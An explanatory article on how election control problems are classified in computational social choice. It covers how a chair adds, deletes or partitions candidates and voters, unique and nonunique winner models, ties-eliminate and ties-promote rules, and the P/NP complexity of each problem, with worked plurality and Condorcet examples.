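# How election control problems are classified: goals, actions, tie rules and manipulative voters

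## What is election control, and how is its difficulty measured?

Election control is an attempt by the organisers of an election to change its result by changing who stands, who votes, or how candidates or voters are split into preliminary rounds. The voters' preferences stay the same. Researchers in computational social choice, which combines computer science and voting theory, treat each form of control as a computational problem and study how hard it is to work out whether an attempt can succeed. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 forms of control that the literature treats as standard.

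Most of them have rough counterparts in real elections. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2006), in *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*, cite the vans that parties use to bring supporters to the polls, the pressure on Ralph Nader to withdraw from the American presidential races of 2000 and 2004, and the redrawing of congressional districts. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, give the example of a lecturer who deletes voters by handing out course evaluations on a day when the dissatisfied students are away. They also note that software can use voting, for instance to merge several rankings of web pages, and that such elections could have thousands or millions of "voters" and "candidates". At that scale nobody can find a successful attack by inspection, so the running time of the best algorithm matters.

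### Elections and voting rules

An election (C, V) consists of a finite set C of candidates and a list V of votes. Under most rules, a vote is a strict ranking of all the candidates from best to worst. If a candidate leaves the race, the remaining candidates keep their order in each vote. A voting rule takes an election and returns a set of winners, which is a subset of C. This set may be empty, or it may contain several candidates, who then tie.

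Five rules recur throughout the subject:

- Plurality gives a candidate one point for every vote that ranks the candidate first.
- Veto gives a candidate one point for every vote that does not rank the candidate last.
- Borda, with m candidates, gives m − i points for each i-th place, so that three candidates earn 2, 1 and 0 points from a vote.
- Approval voting replaces rankings with a yes or a no for each candidate, and counts the yeses.
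- Condorcet voting elects a candidate only if that candidate beats every other one head to head, each time with a strict majority of the voters.

Under the first four rules, every candidate with the highest total wins. The rules that work on rankings can give different results, as in an election that Faliszewski and colleagues use to illustrate Borda. In that election, five voters rank a > b > c, five rank b > a > c, and one ranks c > a > b.

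| Rule | What counts | a | b | c | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | 5 | 5 | 1 | a and b |
| Veto | Votes without a last place | 11 | 10 | 1 | a |
| Borda | Points | 16 | 15 | 2 | a |
| Condorcet | Head-to-head victories | 2 | 1 | 0 | a |

Condorcet voting never has more than one winner, because two candidates cannot both beat each other, but it can have none. If three voters rank the candidates a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. The definition of a voting rule therefore has to allow an empty set of winners.

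Suppose the organiser of the eleven-voter election uses plurality and wants a to win alone. The organiser can achieve this by removing c from the ballot, which is an example of control. The last voter's ranking becomes a > b, and a wins by six to five. In manipulation, voters misreport their own preferences. For example, if the five supporters of b submitted b > c > a under Borda, a would drop to 11 points and b would win with 15. In bribery, an outsider pays for changes to other people's votes. Under plurality, b would win if one supporter of a agreed to put b first.

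### The chair and what the chair knows

Researchers call the agent who changes the election's structure the chair, whether or not that agent holds that office. In constructive control, the chair wants one distinguished candidate, p, to win, and in destructive control, the chair wants to stop p from winning.

The standard model also assumes that the chair knows every vote in advance. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend this assumption partly as realistic, since in a university department most people know where everyone stands after long discussions. Their stronger argument is mathematical. A model that allows the chair's information to be more or less complete includes full information as one case. If no fast algorithm exists for that case, none exists for the broader model either.

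Only hardness results carry over from the full-information model to a broader one. A fast method for a chair who knows every ballot may be useless to a chair who has to guess. Even hardness carries over only if the broader model includes full knowledge as a possible case, so a model that always hides some votes would need its own proof. Full information is still the cautious assumption for anyone who hopes that computational difficulty will protect elections, because it gives the attacker as much information as possible.

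### Decision problems, P and NP

To measure difficulty, researchers turn the chair's task into a decision problem: a question with a yes-or-no answer for every possible input. Each input is an instance. Constructive control by deleting candidates, for example, has this form:

Given an election (C, V), a candidate p in C and a whole number k, is there a set of at most k candidates, not including p, whose removal makes p the only winner?

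Under plurality, the eleven-voter election with p = a and k = 1 is a yes-instance, because the chair can delete c. With p = c and k = 1 it is a no-instance, because whichever rival the chair deletes, the other beats c by ten to one. Formally, the problem is the set of its yes-instances, which later lets us ask whether two control problems are the same.

The chair can try every option when there are three candidates, but with 40 rivals there are 2⁴⁰ sets of candidates to delete, more than a trillion, and each further rival doubles the number. Complexity theory mainly distinguishes this exponential growth from polynomial growth, in which the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The length of the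 input depends on its format, and papers in this literature list each ballot separately, without shorthand such as "a million copies of a > b > c".

The class NP contains the decision problems in which every yes-instance has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In control by deleting candidates, the proof is a list of candidates to delete, and a computer checks it by deleting them and recounting the votes. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use Sudoku as an example, since filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can confirm a yes-instance without being given a proof. Whether the two classes are equal is the P versus NP question, which has been open for 55 years. Most computer scientists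 expect them to differ.

Since nobody has proved that, hardness results in this field are relative. They rest on reductions. A many-one reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure f that turns each instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B with the same answer:

x ∈ A if and only if f(x) ∈ B.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), imagines an employee of Meta who must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. We can reduce this task to finding 300 users among whom no two are friends by turning every pair of friends into strangers and every pair of strangers into friends. A group of 300 mutual friends in the old network is then a group of 300 mutual strangers in the new one, and vice versa. So a fast algorithm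 for finding strangers would also give a fast algorithm for finding friends.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. According to Fortnow, tens of thousands of problems are known to be NP-complete, and either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. To prove that a control problem is NP-hard, one starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard and shows how to turn each of its instances into a set of candidates, a list of votes and any limit on the chair's actions, so that the chair can succeed exactly when the answer to the original instance is yes. Reducing control to a hard problem would not show that control is hard, because easy problems can be reduced to hard ones too.

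*Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control* points out that the question "is p the only winner?" reduces to constructive control by deleting candidates when k, the number of candidates the chair may delete, is set to 0. Any rule whose winners are hard to compute therefore has hard control problems too, though this hardness is not a merit of the rule. One example is the rule Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876, which elects whichever candidate needs the fewest swaps of neighbours in the voters' rankings to become a Condorcet winner. Deciding who has won under that rule is NP-hard. A computer can find the winners under the five rules above in polynomial time, so any hardness in their control problems comes from the chair's search for a plan.

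### Immune, vulnerable and resistant

The difficulty of control matters only if control is possible, so the standard terms first describe whether it is. Hemaspaandra and colleagues set out these terms for the case in which "winning" means winning alone. A voting rule is *immune* to a type of constructive control if the chair can never use that type of control to make a candidate the unique winner who was not already. It is immune to a type of destructive control if the chair can never use it to stop a unique winner from winning alone. A rule that is not immune to a type of control is *susceptible* to it.

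Condorcet voting is immune to constructive control by adding candidates. If p is not the Condorcet winner, some rival already in the race ties or beats p head to head. Adding candidates does not change that result, so p still does not win. One example is enough to prove susceptibility, and the eleven-voter election shows that plurality is susceptible to constructive control by deleting candidates.

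A rule that is susceptible to a type of control is *vulnerable* to it if the decision problem is in P, and *resistant* if the problem is NP-hard. For example, plurality is vulnerable to constructive control by adding voters. The chair registers new voters who rank p first, one at a time, until p leads alone or no more such voters are available or allowed. Adding any other voter cannot help p.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a rule *certifiably vulnerable* if it is susceptible and a polynomial-time algorithm produces the chair's best action. For adding and deleting, the best action is the one with the fewest additions or deletions. For partition, it is any split that works. An algorithm could in principle determine that a successful attack exists without finding it, but Faliszewski and colleagues report that for every vulnerable case in their table of results for plurality, Condorcet and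 approval voting, an algorithm also gives the exact steps.

| Label | Can the chair ever succeed in changing p's status? | Complexity of the decision problem |
|---|---|---|
| Immune (I) | Never | Normally in P |
| Vulnerable (V) | In some elections | In P |
| Resistant (R) | In some elections | NP-hard |

Immunity is the best protection a rule can offer, yet it is listed under P, the class of easy problems, because the control question is easy to answer. If p already wins alone, the answer to the constructive question is yes, because the chair can leave the election untouched. If p does not, immunity guarantees that the answer is no. Answering the question only requires counting the votes as they stand, so *Control in Computational Social Choice*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Kaczmarek and colleagues, describes the problem as trivial and thus in P. The exceptions are rules like Dodgson's, under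 which finding the winner is itself hard. A table that records only "P" or "NP-hard" therefore groups rules that the chair can never exploit with rules that the chair can easily exploit.

The meaning of "resistant" has shifted slightly. Hemaspaandra and colleagues at first required the control problem to be NP-complete, following earlier usage, although they thought NP-hardness was the more natural condition. The two conditions are equivalent for the rules they studied, because a proposed control action can be checked by recounting the votes, which places every control problem in NP. According to *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2011), the NP-hardness definition had since become more common. Under either definition, the distinction between vulnerable and resistant assumes that P and NP differ. If they were equal, the NP-complete cases would also be vulnerable, at least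 in theory.

### Where the questions came from

Complexity was first proposed as a defence against manipulation. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, implies that if a non-dictatorial voting rule always picks exactly one winner, and any of at least three candidates can win, then a voter can sometimes gain by lying. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed using rules that make a useful lie hard to find. They gave an example in which the winner is easy to compute but the manipulative voter's problem is NP-complete.

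In 1992 the same three researchers applied the idea to the chair in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* They studied plurality and Condorcet voting under seven constructive actions: adding candidates, deleting candidates, two ways of partitioning candidates, adding voters, deleting voters and partitioning voters. They found immunity in some of these 14 cases, a polynomial-time algorithm in others and NP-completeness in others still.

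Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe studied the destructive form of the same 14 cases in 2005 (journal version 2007). They also added approval voting and changed how ties in preliminary rounds are handled. For their algorithm for partition of voters under plurality, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had required the chair to find a split that produced no ties in either group. Hemaspaandra and colleagues allowed ties and defined two rules for handling them, one that sends every tied winner to the final round and another that sends none.

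## Which goals and which ways of adding or deleting are distinguished?

Adding and deleting change an election in a single step, without preliminary rounds, which makes them the simplest forms of control to define. Each definition combines a goal, a meaning of "winning" and an action. A small plurality election, which Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022) use in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, is enough to show how these choices matter. It has three candidates and four votes:

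- two votes a > b > c
- one vote a > c > b
- one vote b > c > a

Candidate a has three first places, b has one and c has none, so a wins alone.

### Goals and winner models

The constructive and destructive goals are both ambiguous until we decide what a tie for first place means. In the unique-winner model (UW), a candidate who ties has not won. In the nonunique-winner model (NUW), a candidate who ties has won. This gives four versions of the chair's goal:

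| | Unique-winner model (UW) | Nonunique-winner model (NUW) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive control (CC) | p is the only winner | p is a winner, alone or tied |
| Destructive control (DC) | p is not the only winner | p is not a winner at all |

Since a voting rule may return no winners, a destructive chair can succeed without anyone else winning.

Suppose that three more people could register to vote in the four-vote election, and that all three rank b first. One chair wants to elect b, and another wants to stop a. The answers depend on how many of the three the chair may add:

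| Voters the chair may add | Closest result (a–b) | CC for b, UW | CC for b, NUW | DC for a, UW | DC for a, NUW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 3–2 | No | No | No | No |
| At most 2 | 3–3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| At most 3 | 3–4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With two new voters, a and b tie. This achieves the constructive goal of electing b in NUW but not in UW, and the destructive goal of stopping a in UW but not in NUW. Under every voting rule, UW is the stricter model for a constructive chair and the more lenient one for a destructive chair. An action that makes p the only winner also makes p a winner, so every yes-instance of a constructive problem in UW is also a yes-instance in NUW. An action that keeps p out of the winning set also keeps p from winning alone, so every yes-instance of a destructive problem in NUW is also a yes-instance in UW.

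The destructive labels are easy to mix up. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) swaps them in its informal description, although its formal definition agrees with the table above.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick used UW in 1992, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues kept it in 2005 so that readers could compare the results. Later papers have moved towards NUW. In *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (2012), Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton call NUW clearly the more natural model. They object that UW builds a decision about tie-breaking into the definition of winning, and point out that research on manipulation almost always uses NUW. The complexity is often the same in both models. For example, *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) proves all its control results in both. But the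 answer for a particular election can differ, as it does here with two new voters, so the two versions are different problems under plurality.

### The five actions

In each add or delete problem, the input specifies what the chair may choose from, and the question is whether any permitted choice achieves the goal in the resulting election.

| Action | Input | The chair chooses | Resulting election |
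|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates (AC) | Disjoint candidate sets C and A, votes V over C ∪ A, p ∈ C, whole number k | A′ ⊆ A with at most k members | (C ∪ A′, V) |
| Adding candidates without limit (UAC) | Disjoint candidate sets C and A, votes V over C ∪ A, p ∈ C | Any A′ ⊆ A | (C ∪ A′, V) |
| Deleting candidates (DC) | Election (C, V), p ∈ C, whole number k | C′ ⊆ C with at most k members, not including p | (C − C′, V) |
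| Adding voters (AV) | Candidate set C, lists of votes V and W over C, p ∈ C, whole number k | W′ ⊆ W with at most k votes | (C, V ∪ W′) |
| Deleting voters (DV) | Election (C, V), p ∈ C, whole number k | V′ ⊆ V with at most k votes | (C, V − V′) |

Combining a row with one of the four goals gives a complete decision problem. For example, constructive control by adding voters in UW is this problem: given C, V, W, p and k, is there a list W′ of at most k votes from W such that p is the only winner of (C, V ∪ W′)? Changing "the only winner" to "a winner" gives the NUW version, and inserting "not" after "p is" in either version gives its destructive counterpart.

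Because "at most k" includes zero, the chair may do nothing, so the constructive and destructive questions are not opposites. Suppose k = 3 and b wins if the chair adds all three available new voters but not if the chair adds none. Then both answers are yes for p = b. The two questions are opposites only when the chair has no real choice, such as when k = 0.

Deleting voters works much like adding them in this election. If the chair removes two of a's three supporters, a and b tie at one vote each. If the chair removes all three, b wins by one vote to none.

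Control by deleting candidates can require far fewer deletions than control by deleting voters. Deleting only candidate a turns the four votes into b > c, b > c, c > b and b > c, and b wins by three to one. Under plurality, deleting a voter lowers one candidate's score by one point, while deleting a candidate transfers all of that candidate's votes at once, possibly to several rivals.

Adding candidates does the opposite, splitting the support of those already standing. The set A contains the possible newcomers, whom the literature calls spoiler candidates. Each ballot in the input already ranks them, so the chair knows how everyone would vote if any of them stood.

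Suppose that d and e could join the four-vote election, and that the full ballots are these:

- d > a > b > c > e
- e > a > b > c > d
- a > c > b > d > e
- b > c > a > d > e

Without d and e, these are the original four votes. If either d or e enters alone, a loses one supporter but still leads with two votes, while b and the new candidate have one each. If both enter, a, b, d and e tie with one vote each. A chair who wants b to win therefore fails with k = 1 and succeeds with k = 2, but only in NUW, because b only ties for first. Without a limit, the chair can add both, so the answers are the same as for k = 2.

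### Why only adding candidates has an unlimited version

The unlimited version of adding candidates is the older of the two. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick limited deleting candidates, adding voters and deleting voters, but let the chair add any number of the available candidates. They acknowledged this asymmetry in a passage that *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* quotes, calling the exact formulation partly "a matter of taste" and adding that both versions had the same complexity for the problems they discussed. Carleton and colleagues suggest that the three may simply have chosen the version for which they had results.

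Limiting deletions makes sense because a constructive chair who could delete any number of candidates would remove all of p's rivals, and p would win under any rule that elects a sole candidate. Similarly, under plurality, a chair who could delete any number of voters would keep only p's supporters. Neither argument applies to adding voters. An unlimited version would make as much sense there as it does for adding candidates, so the lack of one is best understood as a historical accident.

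It matters all the same, because the limit can change the complexity. The clearest case is Copeland voting, which compares every pair of candidates head to head. A victory earns one point and a tie earns α points, where α is a fixed number from 0 to 1. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2007), in *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control*, give these results for constructive control by adding candidates, which hold in both winner models:

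| Value of α | With a limit (AC) | Without a limit (UAC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | NP-hard | In P |
| Strictly between 0 and 1 | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| 1 | NP-hard | In P |

The two easy cases are α = 0 and α = 1, where p earns either a full point or nothing from each spoiler. Adding a spoiler from whom p earns nothing cannot help p, because it lowers no rival's score. The chair can therefore begin by adding every spoiler from whom p earns a full point.

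One of these spoilers, d, may then block p by scoring more than p (or, in UW, at least as much). The chair has to remove d, because removing any other spoiler would lower p's score by a full point and d's by at most one, so d would still block p. The chair repeats this step until no added spoiler blocks p, then checks the original candidates. If one of them still blocks p, then by the same reasoning no other selection would have worked. The procedure needs at most one recount per spoiler, so it runs in polynomial time.

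This method fails when the chair can add at most k spoilers, because the chair may be unable to add all the helpful ones and then has to find the right combination of k or fewer. It also fails when α is strictly between 0 and 1. A spoiler who ties with p then gives p only part of a point, which helps p against rivals who lose to that spoiler but hurts p against rivals who beat the spoiler. The chair therefore has to weigh combinations even without a limit.

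*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* introduced the limited version for this reason and made it the default meaning of AC. In earlier papers, AC means the unlimited version. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton suggest treating the unlimited version as "deprecated", but they and others still report results for it, partly so that readers can compare new tables with old ones.

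### Why the chair may not delete p

In the four-vote election, a destructive chair cannot prevent candidate a's victory by deleting other candidates. Candidate a beats c by three to one if b leaves, beats b by three to one if c leaves, and is the only candidate if both leave. If the chair could delete a, the answer would be yes whenever k is at least 1.

The same shortcut would work under any voting rule, since a candidate who is not running cannot win. Hemaspaandra and colleagues excluded it when they defined the destructive problem. They explain that otherwise every rule whose winners are easy to compute would be trivially vulnerable, and the problem could not be used to tell rules apart. With the exclusion, the problem is to determine whether p's victory depends on which rivals are running.

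The constructive problem does not need a rule against deleting p, because deleting p could never make p win. Recent papers, including that of Chavrimootoo and colleagues, nevertheless include the rule in both versions, so that the destructive definition differs from the constructive one only in its goal. Short definitions sometimes omit it. In their survey, Chen and colleagues ask only whether the chair can delete at most k candidates so that the distinguished candidate does not win. Read literally, that would allow the chair to delete p, but their table of results lists plurality as resistant to this type of control, which makes sense only if p has to stay in the race.

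### Names and number of control types

A control problem's full name lists its parts in a fixed order. In Plurality-CC-DC-UW, "Plurality" is the voting rule, "CC" means constructive control, "DC" means deleting candidates, and "UW" is the winner model. "DC" means destructive control when it comes right after the voting rule and deleting candidates when it comes next, so Plurality-DC-DC-UW uses it in both senses. The name without the voting rule, such as CC-DC-UW, is a control type, which we can study under any rule.

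With the rule included, the name stands for the set of all yes-instances. If (C, V) is the four-vote election, then

(C, V, b, 1) ∈ Plurality-CC-DC-UW,

because deleting one candidate, a, makes b the only winner. In contrast, (C, V, a, 2) is not in Plurality-DC-DC-UW, since a still wins alone whichever rivals the chair deletes.

Other papers write the same names differently. Many combine the goal and the action, as in CCDC or DCAV, and mention the winner model only in the text. Papers abbreviate unlimited adding of candidates as UAC, AUC, or AC with a subscript u.

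The remaining standard actions split the candidates or the voters into preliminary rounds. There are three such partition actions, each with two possible rules for ties in those rounds, and their names include the tie rule, as in CC-PV-TE-UW. The full count is then:

- 5 add and delete actions + 3 partition actions × 2 tie rules = 11
- 11 × 2 goals × 2 winner models = 44

Of these 44 types, 20 involve adding or deleting and 24 involve partition. Older papers often give smaller totals for the same family. For example, *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* refers to 20 basic types because it lists unlimited adding separately and does not count the two winner models as different types. Including unlimited adding for both goals brings the total to 22, and counting each type in both winner models doubles it to 44.

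Some extensions, such as replacement control and multimode control, fall outside the 44. Loreggia, Narodytska and colleagues describe replacement control, in which the chair exchanges candidates or votes for others, in *Controlling Elections by Replacing Candidates or Votes*. Multimode control, from Faliszewski and colleagues, combines several kinds of adding and deleting in one attack.

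## How does control by partition work, and what happens to candidates who tie?

In control by partition, the chair splits the voters or the candidates into two groups for a preliminary round, without adding or deleting anyone. The candidates who get through that round compete in a final round. For example, a university department might split into two subcommittees that each nominate someone for a post, and the whole department then chooses between the nominees.

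### The three partition actions

The input to a partition problem is an election (C, V) and a distinguished candidate p, with no number k. The question is whether any split achieves the chair's goal in the final round.

| Action | The chair splits | First round | Candidates in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition of voters (PV) | V into V₁ and V₂ | (C, V₁) and (C, V₂) | Everyone who gets through either election |
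| Run-off partition of candidates (RPC) | C into C₁ and C₂ | (C₁, V) and (C₂, V) | Everyone who gets through either election |
| Partition of candidates (PC) | C into C₁ and C₂ | (C₁, V) only | Everyone who gets through, plus all of C₂ |

Every election in both rounds uses the same voting rule. All the voters in V vote in the final round, even in PV, where each voter took part in only one of the two first-round elections. Chavrimootoo and colleagues state this explicitly, while some earlier definitions leave it implicit.

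Rothe's lecture slides, *Preference Aggregation by Voting*, contain a small example of PV under plurality, with eight voters:

- three votes a > c > b
- two votes b > a > c
- three votes c > a > b

Candidates a and c tie with three first places each. A chair who wants c to win puts two of a's supporters in a group with all three of c's, and c wins that group three to two. The other group contains a's remaining supporter and b's two supporters, so b wins two to one. In the final, c beats b six to two. If a had reached the final instead of b, a would have beaten c five to three.

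Another of Rothe's examples works for both ways of splitting the candidates. Three voters rank c > a > b > d, two rank a > d > b > c, and two rank b > d > a > c, so c wins under plurality. A chair who wants to stop c puts a and c in C₁ and b and d in C₂. Candidate a then beats c by four to three, eliminating c. In PC, a next faces both b and d and wins with five votes to b's two. In RPC, b first has to beat d, and a then beats b by five to two. The only difference between the two actions is that the members of C₂ skip the first round in PC. For that reason, *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) calls PC the "bye" version.

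Because everyone votes in the final, the split affects the result only by determining which candidates are missing from it. If a split makes p the only winner, the chair could have achieved the same result by deleting everyone who failed to reach the final. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use this fact to show that any rule susceptible to constructive control by partition is also susceptible to constructive control by deleting candidates. Partition gives the chair less freedom than deletion, since a candidate is removed only by failing to get through a first-round election. However, a destructive chair may use partition to have p eliminated in the first round, but may not delete p.

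The groups can be any size, and one can be empty. Erdélyi and colleagues consider the standard partition models a poor fit for many real elections. They note that the chair could divide a state of 100 million people into one district with three voters and another with everyone else. In RPC under plurality, the chair can guarantee a candidate a place in the final by putting that candidate alone in a group.

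### Ties-eliminate and ties-promote

Rothe's two examples have no ties in the first round. When there are ties, the problem has to specify who goes through, and the literature uses two rules:

- **Ties-eliminate (TE):** a candidate advances from a first-round election only by winning it alone. If several candidates tie for first place, or if nobody wins, then nobody advances from that election.
- **Ties-promote (TP):** every winner of a first-round election advances, whether alone or tied.

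Both rules apply only to the first round. In the final, the winner model (UW or NUW) determines whether a tie counts as winning. The tie rule is part of the problem's definition, so the chair can choose a split that produces a tie but not what happens to the tied candidates. If nobody reaches the final, nobody wins the election, so a constructive chair fails and a destructive one succeeds.

Under Condorcet voting, TE and TP are identical, because there is never more than one winner. There may be none, though, and a chair can exploit that. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give an election with seven votes:

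- two votes c > a > b
- one vote c > b > a
- one vote b > a > c
- one vote b > c > a
- one vote a > b > c
- one vote a > c > b

Candidate c beats each rival by four to three and is therefore the Condorcet winner. Suppose the chair puts two voters in one group, who rank the candidates c > a > b and a > c > b. In that group a and c draw, so there is no Condorcet winner and nobody advances. Among the other five voters, b beats both a and c by three to two, so b is alone in the final and wins.

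Under plurality, the choice between TE and TP can decide whether the chair succeeds. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use five votes to show that PV can work under TE:

- two votes a > b > c
- two votes b > a > c
- one vote c > a > b

The chair wants c to win, although c has only one supporter and would lose to either a or b by four votes to one. The chair puts that supporter alone in one group and the other four voters in the other. Candidate c wins the first group. In the second, a and b tie at two votes each, so the ties-eliminate (TE) rule removes both, and c wins as the only finalist.

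This is the only one of the 16 possible splits that works. If c's supporter shared a group with any other voter, c would at best tie for first place there and be eliminated under TE.

Under TP, no split makes c win. One of the two groups does not contain c's supporter. If that group has any voters, they all rank a or b first, so at least one of those two candidates advances. If it is empty, all three candidates tie at zero votes and advance. So c faces a or b in any final it reaches. Against only one of them, c loses by four votes to one, and against both, c gets one vote to their two each. Since c does not even tie for first place, the answer is no in both winner models.

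Removing one of b's supporters turns this into an example of destructive control. Now a wins alone, with two votes to one each for b and c. Under TE, the chair can prevent this by pairing one of a's supporters with b's supporter and the other with c's. Both groups tie, so the final has no candidates. Under TP, no split stops a from winning. Each rival has only one vote, so a wins or ties in any group that contains one of a's supporters, and then wins the final against any opponents.

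These examples might suggest that TE always favours the chair, but it does not. Consider PV under plurality with four candidates and these five votes:

- p > a > b > d
- a > b > p > d
- b > a > p > d (two votes)
- d > p > a > b

Suppose the chair wants p to win in NUW, where a tie for first place is enough. Under TP, the chair can group p's supporter with a's, so that p and a tie and both advance. In the other group, b beats d two to one. In the final, d's supporter votes for p, so p and b tie for first with two votes each. Under TE, p can advance only if p's supporter is alone in a group. The other four voters then send b to the final, and b beats p three to two. The chair does better under TP because a also reaches the final and keeps a vote that would otherwise go to b.

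A tie rule can therefore help or hurt the chair, depending on the election. It can also change the complexity of a control problem, as it does for PV under plurality.

### The earlier model without ties

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick used neither tie rule in their 1992 algorithm for PV under plurality, which required a split with no ties in either group. Chavrimootoo and colleagues write that the 1992 paper ignored ties. *Anyone but Him* describes this more exactly, since the 1992 paper excluded ties for this algorithm.

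In the five-vote election, the chair who wants c to win fails under this model too, because the only split that works under TE depends on a tie between a and b. Under TE, a chair can use a tie to eliminate strong rivals, but the 1992 no-ties model rules out that strategy.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues replaced the requirement with TE and TP because they found explicit tie rules more natural, though they did not argue the point at length. The older model has one problem that appears when three voters each rank a different candidate first. Every split then produces a tie, even the one that leaves a group empty, so the chair has no permitted split. If the same requirement applied to destructive control, the chair would count as unable to stop any of the candidates from winning alone, even though none of them was winning alone to begin with. TE and TP avoid this because they give a result for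 every split.

### Matching the tie rule to the winner model

TE and TP deal with ties in the first round, and the winner models deal with ties in the final, so the two choices can treat the same tie differently. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a > b and b > a under plurality, and we combine TE with NUW. If both voters are in the same group, a and b tie and TE eliminates both. If the voters are in separate groups, a and b both reach the final, tie there, and both win under NUW.

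Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton recommend treating ties the same way in both rounds. They consider TE the only reasonable choice in UW, where a tie never counts as winning, and TP the only reasonable choice in NUW, where a tie always counts. This would keep 12 of the 24 standard partition types.

Researchers have not adopted it as a restriction. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton themselves follow the usual practice and study both tie rules in NUW. The mixed combinations are still well-defined problems, and a real organisation could have such rules. For example, a subcommittee may be allowed to nominate only an outright winner, while the final vote can elect joint winners.

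### When the chair breaks the ties

In some elections the chair decides ties. The US vice president, for example, has a casting vote in the Senate. Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh (2013), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?*, treat this power as a separate form of control. The chair chooses a tie-breaking rule, which picks one candidate from any set of tied candidates, but does not change the candidates, voters or rounds. The decision problem is whether, given the votes and a candidate p, some tie-breaking rule makes p the only winner.

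This problem is not among the 44 standard types, and neither TE nor TP is a version of it. A casting vote would not help c in the five-vote election, because the chair could only choose whether a or b advanced from their tied group, and either would beat c in the final. Candidate c wins under TE only because the tie eliminates both a and b.

Mattei and colleagues also point out that assuming full information is more realistic for tie-breaking than for other control problems. The chair has usually seen the votes before having to break a tie, but has to predict how people will rank a new candidate before introducing one.

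The complexity depends mainly on when ties occur. If the chair only chooses among the winners at the end, as under plurality, veto, Borda or Copeland, the problem is easy because p can win exactly when p is one of the tied winners. Ties that occur earlier can affect later rounds, and the problem is then often NP-complete.

| Voting rule | Where the chair breaks ties | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto, Borda, Copeland | Among the final winners | In P |
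| Nanson (each round removes everyone with a below-average Borda score) | Among the final winners | In P |
| Baldwin (each round removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score) | In any round | NP-complete |
| Single transferable vote (STV; each round removes the candidate with the fewest first places) | In any round | NP-complete |
| Knockout cup, each candidate entered once | In any match | In P |
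| Knockout cup of any shape, candidates entered repeatedly | In any match | NP-complete |

Nanson's and Baldwin's rules both eliminate candidates by their Borda scores. Nanson's rule removes all candidates with below-average scores together, so the chair has nothing to decide until the end. Under Baldwin's rule, several candidates may tie for the lowest score, and the chair's choice of whom to remove changes the scores in the next round.

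A knockout cup pairs candidates in matches, and the candidate more voters prefer advances. If each candidate enters only once, the chair can work upwards from the first matches, listing every candidate who could win each match. The two sides of a match involve different candidates, so the chair's choices on one side never restrict the choices on the other.

That independence disappears if candidates can enter more than once. Mattei and colleagues prove that the problem is then NP-complete by reducing 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, to it. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", can be set to true or false so that at least one part of every clause holds.

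The reduction builds a cup with p, one candidate for each clause, and two candidates for each variable, one standing for "true" and the other for "false". The head-to-head results are as follows:

- The two candidates for the same variable tie.
- Candidate p beats every variable candidate.
- A clause candidate beats p, and loses only to the three variable candidates that would satisfy the clause.

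Each clause has its own section of the cup. In the section for the example clause, "x is true" first plays "x is false", and the same happens for y and z. All three matches are ties, so the chair picks the winners. The clause candidate then plays the three winners one after another. If at least one of them satisfies the clause, that candidate knocks the clause candidate out, and a variable candidate wins the section and then loses to p. If none of them satisfies the clause, the clause candidate wins the section and beats p.

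Candidate p has to beat the winner of every section. The tie between "x is true" and "x is false" may come up in many sections, but a tie-breaking rule always settles the same tie in the same way. The chair's decisions therefore give each variable a single value in the cup, and p wins exactly when those values satisfy every clause. This means that a fast method for choosing how to break the ties so that p wins would also solve 3SAT quickly.

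Two stages can be enough to make the problem hard. Mattei and colleagues consider a rule in which veto eliminates half of the candidates and plurality then chooses among the rest. In their construction, one candidate is last on every ballot and all the others tie, so the chair can decide which of the tied candidates survive. The chair's problem is then close to constructive control by deleting candidates under plurality, and they adapt the NP-hardness proof for that problem.

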